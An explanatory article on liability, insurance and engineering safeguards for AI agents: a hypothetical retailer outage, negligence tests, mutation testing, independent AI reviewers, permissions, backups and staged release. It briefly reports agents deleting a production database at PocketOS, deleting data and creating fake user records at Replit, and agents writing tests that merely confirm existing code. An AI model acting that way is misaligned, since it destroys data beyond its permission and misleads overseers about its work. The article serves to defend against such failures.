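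Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered policies with Lloyd's of London underwriters that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits a chatbot whose accuracy drops after an update, but it is less useful when an agent makes no more mistakes than expected and one of them is very expensive. To price cover sensibly, insurers also need to estimate how often agents cause losses, and public reports do not provide that rate.

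### Who pays for a million-dollar outage?

A hypothetical retailer also lets other sellers use its website. A coding agent changes the payment software, the change passes every test, and an employee approves it. The checkout then fails for 20 hours. The retailer loses $800,000 in profit ($40,000 an hour), spends $100,000 on repairs, and owes the other sellers $100,000 under their contracts.

The company pays its AI provider $60,000 a year, and the contract caps damages at that amount. Its cyber policy covers repairs and any profit lost after the first eight hours of a system failure, with a $100,000 deductible. The policy covers 12 hours of lost profit ($480,000) and the repairs ($100,000), so the insurer pays $480,000 after the deductible.

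| Situation | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider kept its contract, policy covers the outage | $0 | $480,000 | $520,000 |
| Provider kept its contract, policy excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Provider broke its contract, cap applies, policy excludes AI | $60,000 | $0 | $940,000 |
| Provider was grossly negligent, cap falls, policy excludes AI | Up to $1,000,000 | $0 | The rest |

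The outcome in the last row is the least likely. The provider probably warned in its terms that the agent could write faulty code, so the retailer would have to show much more than that it did. The provider would also point out that the retailer chose the tests, approved the change and released it to every customer at once. If the outage lasted only six hours, like the one on Amazon's shopping site in March, the insurer would not pay for any of the lost profit.

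The sellers don't need to prove that the retailer was careless, because their contracts promise them compensation. Shoppers who simply could not buy anything probably have no claim. So whether the retailer took reasonable care makes no difference to most of the million dollars. It would matter if somebody sued the retailer for negligence, or if the provider wanted to shift part of the blame.

### Does a passing test suite show reasonable care?

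A passed test is evidence of care, but seldom enough by itself. The UK taskforce suggests that courts should look beyond a false output to the careless acts that allowed it, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes this approach for chatbots, but it would also make sense for code. Frankfurt Kurnit lists similar factors for American negligence cases: how the company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its work, kept humans involved and responded to incidents. A passed test is relevant only to the testing factor, and it is weak evidence even of good testing if the agent wrote the tests itself and nobody read them.

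American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose a faulty payment change could cost other people $1 million, and releasing it to a few customers first would reduce the chance of this from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The gradual release would save an expected $800 per change, so if it costs $500, a company that skips it and relies on the tests looks negligent. If a change to a button's colour had perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same loss, even a perfect precaution would save only $10, and the tests may well be enough. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, so the formula serves mainly as a guide.

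If a company has measured how often its automated tests pass faulty work, the results can count against it, because it will have difficulty arguing that a later false pass was unexpected. Skipping the measurement is not obviously safer, since a court may consider it careless not to check.

In the CrowdStrike case, Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. The judge thought the allegation serious enough to support a claim of gross negligence, even though the update had passed CrowdStrike's own checks. A retailer that relied on a passing test result could also be asked whether a simple check it skipped would have revealed the fault.

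The standard is also likely to rise. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that deploying fairly autonomous agents with limited oversight may look reasonable today but could count as negligent once better practices are common. The UK taskforce says professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. If automated review becomes normal, a company could have to explain why it let an agent's change go live without it.

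## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Whether a company took reasonable care depends partly on which precautions were available and what they would have cost. Researchers have measured how many faults better tests and AI reviewers catch, mostly in open-source code. The case for narrow permissions, separate backups and staged release rests mainly on engineering reasoning and incidents such as the PocketOS deletion.

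| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Tests that run the code but check too little | Measured, mostly before AI agents | Computing time, false leads |
| Tests by someone other than the code's author | Tests that repeat the author's misunderstanding | Recommended, with indirect evidence | A second person's time |
| Second AI reviewer | Faults that pass the tests | Measured on planted and benchmark faults | Cents per review, plus time spent on false alarms |
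| Prompts that force thought | Approval without checking | Measured on writing tasks, with mixed results | Time and irritation |
| Reviewer rotation, audits of approvals | Fading attention | Untested proposals | Lost familiarity with the code |
| Narrow permissions, enforced confirmation | Destructive actions | Recommended after incidents | Set-up work, interruptions |
| Separate backups, reversible actions | Lost data | Recommended after incidents | Storage, practice restores |
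| Staged release | Faults that reach every customer at once | Recommended | Slower releases, monitoring |

### Mutation testing on three lines of code

A mutation testing tool makes one small change to a copy of the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, which usually means the tests have a gap.

Suppose the online shop takes 10% off orders of £50 or more:

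```
def price(total):
    if total >= 50: return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The agent writes two tests, which check that a £100 order costs £90 and a £20 order costs £20. Together, the tests run every line of the code, and both pass.

| Planted change | Original two tests | With a test that £50 costs £45 | With a further test that £49 costs £49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 becomes 1.1 | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
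| Last line returns 0 | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| >= becomes > | Survives | Noticed | Noticed |
| 50 becomes 60 | Survives | Noticed | Noticed |
| 50 becomes 40 | Survives | Survives | Noticed |

The original tests cover all the code but detect only two of the five changes. Lu and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 that suggest this is a general problem. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the share of code a test suite runs is not strongly correlated with its ability to find faults. Just and colleagues found that catching planted changes, called mutants, does correlate with catching real faults, although some real faults resemble none of the standard mutants.

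Mutation testing would not have caught the time-zone bug that denied the Vancouver customer a discount. A mutant that switched the expiry check from London time to the customer's own time would have failed the agent's test, and the tool would have counted that failure as a success for the test. It is therefore risky to tell an agent to keep adding tests until no mutant survives, because the agent can do this by writing tests that confirm whatever the code does now.

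Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time. If a test suite takes 10 minutes and the tool plants 200 changes, running every test on every mutant takes about 33 hours. A company can reduce this by planting changes only in newly edited lines and running only the tests that reach them. People also lose time on mutants that behave like the original. If all the shop's prices are in whole pounds, "more than 49" means the same as "at least 50", so no test could tell them apart.

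### Tests from someone who did not write the code

A tester who works from the request, without seeing the code, has a separate chance to notice that "midnight" is ambiguous. Guan and colleagues found that agents write worse tests for their own code than for a correct program, which gives some indirect support for separating testing from coding. But no study described here has measured how many false passes a company avoids this way.

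In the SWEPatchTest benchmark, whoever writes a patch never writes the tests that judge it, yet the best-scoring agent's tests accepted only half of the correct patches. A separate tester can still guess wrong about anything the request leaves out. For example, a programmer and a tester who both live in London might both assume London time. The tester needs a specification that covers these details, or someone to ask. Writing that specification probably takes more work than any other part of this safeguard, though it also helps whoever writes the code.

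Training can also improve the tests that agents write. Lu and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on records of agents repairing software. They then added records of agents writing tests. They selected these records in two ways. One method kept tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix. The other, which they call validation-guided, kept tests that were good at distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones.

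| Training records | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistake | Repairs that succeed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 21% | 25% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| Plus tests selected by reference fix | 59% | 44% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Plus validation-guided tests | 64% | 50% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| Plus twice as many validation-guided tests | 72% | 52% | 3.9% | 71.8% |

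Adding the largest set of test records to the training data raised repair success by 4 to 8 percentage points across three benchmarks, compared with training on repairs alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent also needed about a quarter fewer steps. Learning to write tests seems to help an agent write code. Selecting the test records by the validation-guided method added less than one point on each benchmark, so most of the improvement in repairs came from adding test records at all. The repairs-only model had less training in total, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

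Most deployers don't train their own models, but they can still use the idea. A company could keep the wrong patches its reviewers reject and run later test suites for the same code against them.

### Why a second AI reviewer must be independent

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some faults are hard for everyone, and similar checkers tend to overlook the same ones. If each checker misses a share q of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

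q² + ρq(1 - q).

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults (q = 0.2) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the chance that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. A fault that gets past one checker then has a 60% chance of getting past the other. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing new.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding model and a reviewing model from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they share their architecture and training data. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. The reviewer at the online shop had both problems if it ran on the same model as the agent. Zhong and colleagues found that most AI reviews of agents' code on GitHub came from the agent that wrote the code.

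A model from another company is not fully independent either. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing two weak reviewers with two strong ones could lower q but raise ρ.

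Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model improves reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. When the same model reviewed twice, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for different models.

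The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so part of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a new session. Song worked alone and could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the planted errors.

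### What an AI review adds after the tests pass

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests and a recheck of every label. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

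| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Average cost per review, all efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The models rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stronger tests had exposed, so most of these rejections were not lucky guesses.

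Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, 167 of every 1,000 passing patches would be wrong. Opus at high effort would reject about 92 of these. If its false-alarm rate matched the average, it would also reject about 71 correct patches. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 17% to roughly 9%.

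The reviews would cost roughly $100, but sorting the 163 rejected patches at 20 minutes each would take somebody 54 hours. False alarms can therefore cost much more than the model. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions may make models report errors in correct code, so a more elaborate prompt is not a safe way to catch more faults.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct judgments, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the problem report may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. Without these patches, the study no longer shows that greater effort catches more faults. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a coding tool that requires an AI review before code goes any further. Their conclusion does not promote the tool, though, since they write that no setting is "a strong gate".

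### What developers do with AI comments

Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. They did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, to find out why developers had not adopted them. In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment may still have been useful. Adopted AI suggestions added more code on average than human ones and made the code slightly more complex.

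*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports resolution rates that seem to show far more success, but a comment counts as resolved once somebody closes its thread, which a developer can do without changing anything. In the July study of 54,713 AI comments on Python projects, developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Unresolved comments are not always failures. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads with replies, and in 114 of them the developer accepted the feedback. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

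The 16.6% figure therefore probably understates how often AI comments help, and the 72.9% figure probably overstates it. Cynthia and colleagues also found that comments with ready-made replacement code were more likely to be resolved. A company that optimizes its review tool for resolved comments may therefore get more one-click revisions. In Singh, Sovrano and colleagues' experiment, people accepted such revisions more often when the revisions were wrong and the code was complex.

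A third study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), presented at the MSR conference on mining software repositories, compared agents' pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The study suggests that noisy comments partly explain the lower merge rate, since 60.2% of the abandoned requests with only automated comments had few comments about serious problems.

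That explanation is weak because the researchers did not measure noise in merged requests, and they identified serious comments partly by searching for keywords. Maintainers may not comment on changes they don't want, in which case the automated reviewer did not cause the rejection. A low merge rate also does not show poor reviewing, since a good reviewer should stop bad changes.

### Prompts that make people think before accepting

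A cognitive forcing function is a feature, such as a surgeon's checklist, that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice when such a feature made them engage with the advice than when they only saw an explanation. The most effective versions were also the most disliked, according to a summary by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026).

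Ghosh and colleagues tested two such prompts with 214 participants. Each person used an AI to complete five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and saw the AI's plan and the resulting draft. Three of the five plans had a planted error, for example a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, participants did one of the following:

- identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan (the "assumptions" prompt);
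- picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed (the "what-if" prompt);
- answered both prompts;
- clicked a button to proceed, without a prompt.

People who saw the assumptions prompt overlooked planted errors least often, and those who saw the what-if prompt overlooked them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that saw no prompt. Participants still rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, so staff preference is a poor basis for choosing between such prompts. The groups reported similar mental effort.

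A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. The odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as without a prompt. Another result also reversed: in the raw data, people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors, but in the adjusted model they were more accurate on those tasks. The model may have predicted wrong judgments instead of correct ones, which would explain the reversals and mean that the adjusted analysis supports the assumptions prompt. The paper does not resolve the contradiction.

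The experiment is therefore weak evidence that any prompt reduces over-reliance, and it involved writing tasks, not code. The assumptions prompt seems well suited to errors like the shop's, since asking the approver what the agent assumed about "midnight" could have exposed the problem in seconds. But by the fiftieth change of the week, the approver might click the first answer offered, and the study's one-hour sessions were too short to show how quickly the prompt loses its effect.

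Reviewer rotation and audits of long approval runs are also meant to keep people attentive, but they are still untested proposals. Rotation brings in reviewers who aren't yet used to an agent's work, but they also know less about the project. That could matter, because Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted human suggestions most often (75.8%) when the suggestions shared knowledge of the project.

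A long run of approvals is a good reason to audit a reviewer only where faults are fairly common. If 2% of changes deserve rejection, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 40 in a row 45% of the time. If 10% deserve it, the chance is only 1.5%. A company therefore has to know roughly how common faults are before it accuses anyone of carelessness. To test whether rotating reviewers or auditing them helps, the company could apply these safeguards to randomly chosen teams and compare how many planted faults each team catches.

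### Permissions and confirmations

Even good checks miss some mistakes, so a company also needs to limit the damage a mistake can do. The most direct way is to narrow the agent's permissions. At PocketOS, the agent could not have deleted the database if the token it used had allowed changes only to web domains. Jarmak notes that the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of those abilities.

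A prompt can tell an agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, but the model may still produce the delete command. The storage system can enforce the rule by holding the command until someone approves it with credentials the agent cannot use, so that the agent cannot approve its own request. Jarmak recommends testing such approval steps by submitting a request that a reviewer will reject and checking that the action stops.

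Narrow permissions take work, since somebody has to decide what each task needs, and an agent with too few permissions will stop halfway. Confirmations interrupt people, and Amazon's Eric Brandwine warns that people who get too many requests may approve them without reading, so it makes sense to keep confirmations for rare and destructive actions. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of incident rates with broad and narrow permissions, but the way narrow permissions limit damage is simple enough that a company need not wait for one.

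### Backups, undo and staged release

A backup helps only if an agent's mistake cannot destroy it too. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted. A company should keep at least one copy in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, and practise restoring it. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it depends on the same credentials as the system it protects. Separate copies require storage and staff time, and restoring one loses any data added since it was made, which with a nightly backup could be almost a full day of bookings.

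Making actions reversible can prevent this loss. A delayed deletion, like the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard, gives people time to notice a mistake. For smaller changes, the system can record the old value before each agent edit, so that staff can undo the agent's edits without losing anyone else's work. After the deletion at Replit, staff had to restore old backups by hand, according to the technology news site The Stack, which cited the case as an argument for tools that undo an agent's specific actions. The agent had also created fake user records, which restoring a backup would remove only if the backup predated them.

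Staged release limits the damage from faults that checks missed. A company gives the new version to 1% of customers, watches for problems, and then either expands the release or returns to the old version (a rollback). If CrowdStrike had released its 2024 update to 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

A staged release works best for obvious failures. Suppose the online shop takes 50,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through the new version, and one order in 1,000 would lose its discount because of the time zone. The chance that the day's 500 test orders include even one such case is only 39%. The software would report no error, because it would be refusing the discount exactly as its code specifies. A longer first stage would include more affected customers, but somebody would still have to compare the discounts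 given with those the shop had promised.

Staged release also slows urgent repairs and requires the company to run two versions at once. That can be difficult when the new version changes how the database is organised, because the old version may be unable to read the new records.

### Mistakes that these limits cannot contain

A payment agent must have permission to make payments. If it misreads an invoice and pays £9,400 instead of £4,900, the payment is still within its permissions. Restoring a backup would only remove the company's record of the payment, because the money is already in someone else's account. Disclosing a secret is just as hard to reverse, because the recipient already knows it.

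Payment limits and a delay before money is sent can reduce such losses. A cap of £5,000 would have stopped this payment, but it would not stop a £4,900 payment to the wrong supplier. A company could also require the invoice, order and delivery record to match before payment. This rule checks the agent's work against information the agent did not produce, which a general instruction to be careful does not do.

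Backups protect poorly against slow data corruption. Suppose an agent updates 200 customer addresses a day and gets 1% wrong, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If somebody notices after 90 days, 180 addresses are wrong. The oldest backup, from day 60, already has 120 of them, and restoring it would also discard 30 days of correct updates. Keeping backups longer helps only if the company can tell which records were right. A better safeguard is to compare a sample of changed addresses each week with what customers sent.

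Small mistakes in normal work can cost more than a major data deletion, because nothing stops working, so nobody looks for a cause. Monitoring has to check results against an outside source, such as a bank statement, a customer's message or a stock count.

### Where to put human checks

Reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's value, and a tired reviewer catches less. To decide which actions to check, a company can adapt Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would catch, and L the loss that remains after any undo or restore. The check is worth its cost C if

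p × d × L > C.

The examples below use invented figures and assume that reviewers catch 60% of mistakes.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss that remains | Loss the check prevents, on average | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £40 | 2% | £40 | £0.48 | £2 |
| Code change with staged release | 5% | £500 | £15 | £20 |
| New bank details for a supplier | 0.5% | £50,000 | £150 | £10 |
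| Deleting live storage, no way back | 0.1% | £200,000 | £120 | £5 |
| Deleting live storage with a delay and a separate backup | 0.1% | £2,000 | £1.20 | £5 |

The last two rows show why it makes sense to make actions easier to undo before assigning reviewers. Once the company can undo a deletion, a human check prevents little damage, and the reviewer's time is better spent checking bank details. Even very rare mistakes can justify a check if they are expensive and permanent.

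The refund row doesn't account for repeated errors. An agent that has misread the returns policy will repeat the mistake in every similar case until someone notices. Checking every refund would cost too much, but random checks would reveal such a problem fairly quickly. If an update makes 10% of refunds wrong, a person who carefully checks 30 randomly chosen refunds has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

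The company also has to estimate p, and an absence of complaints is poor evidence that p is low. If somebody properly checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). That may be enough to let the agent issue small refunds alone, but not to let it change bank details, where a 1% error rate would mean an expected loss of £500 per change.

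Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, without treating success at one as evidence about another, and always requiring human approval for some actions. This advice is based on engineering experience, and nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. The shop could let an agent change button colours without review once it has done so reliably, but still send any change to prices or expiry dates to someone who knows where the customers live.
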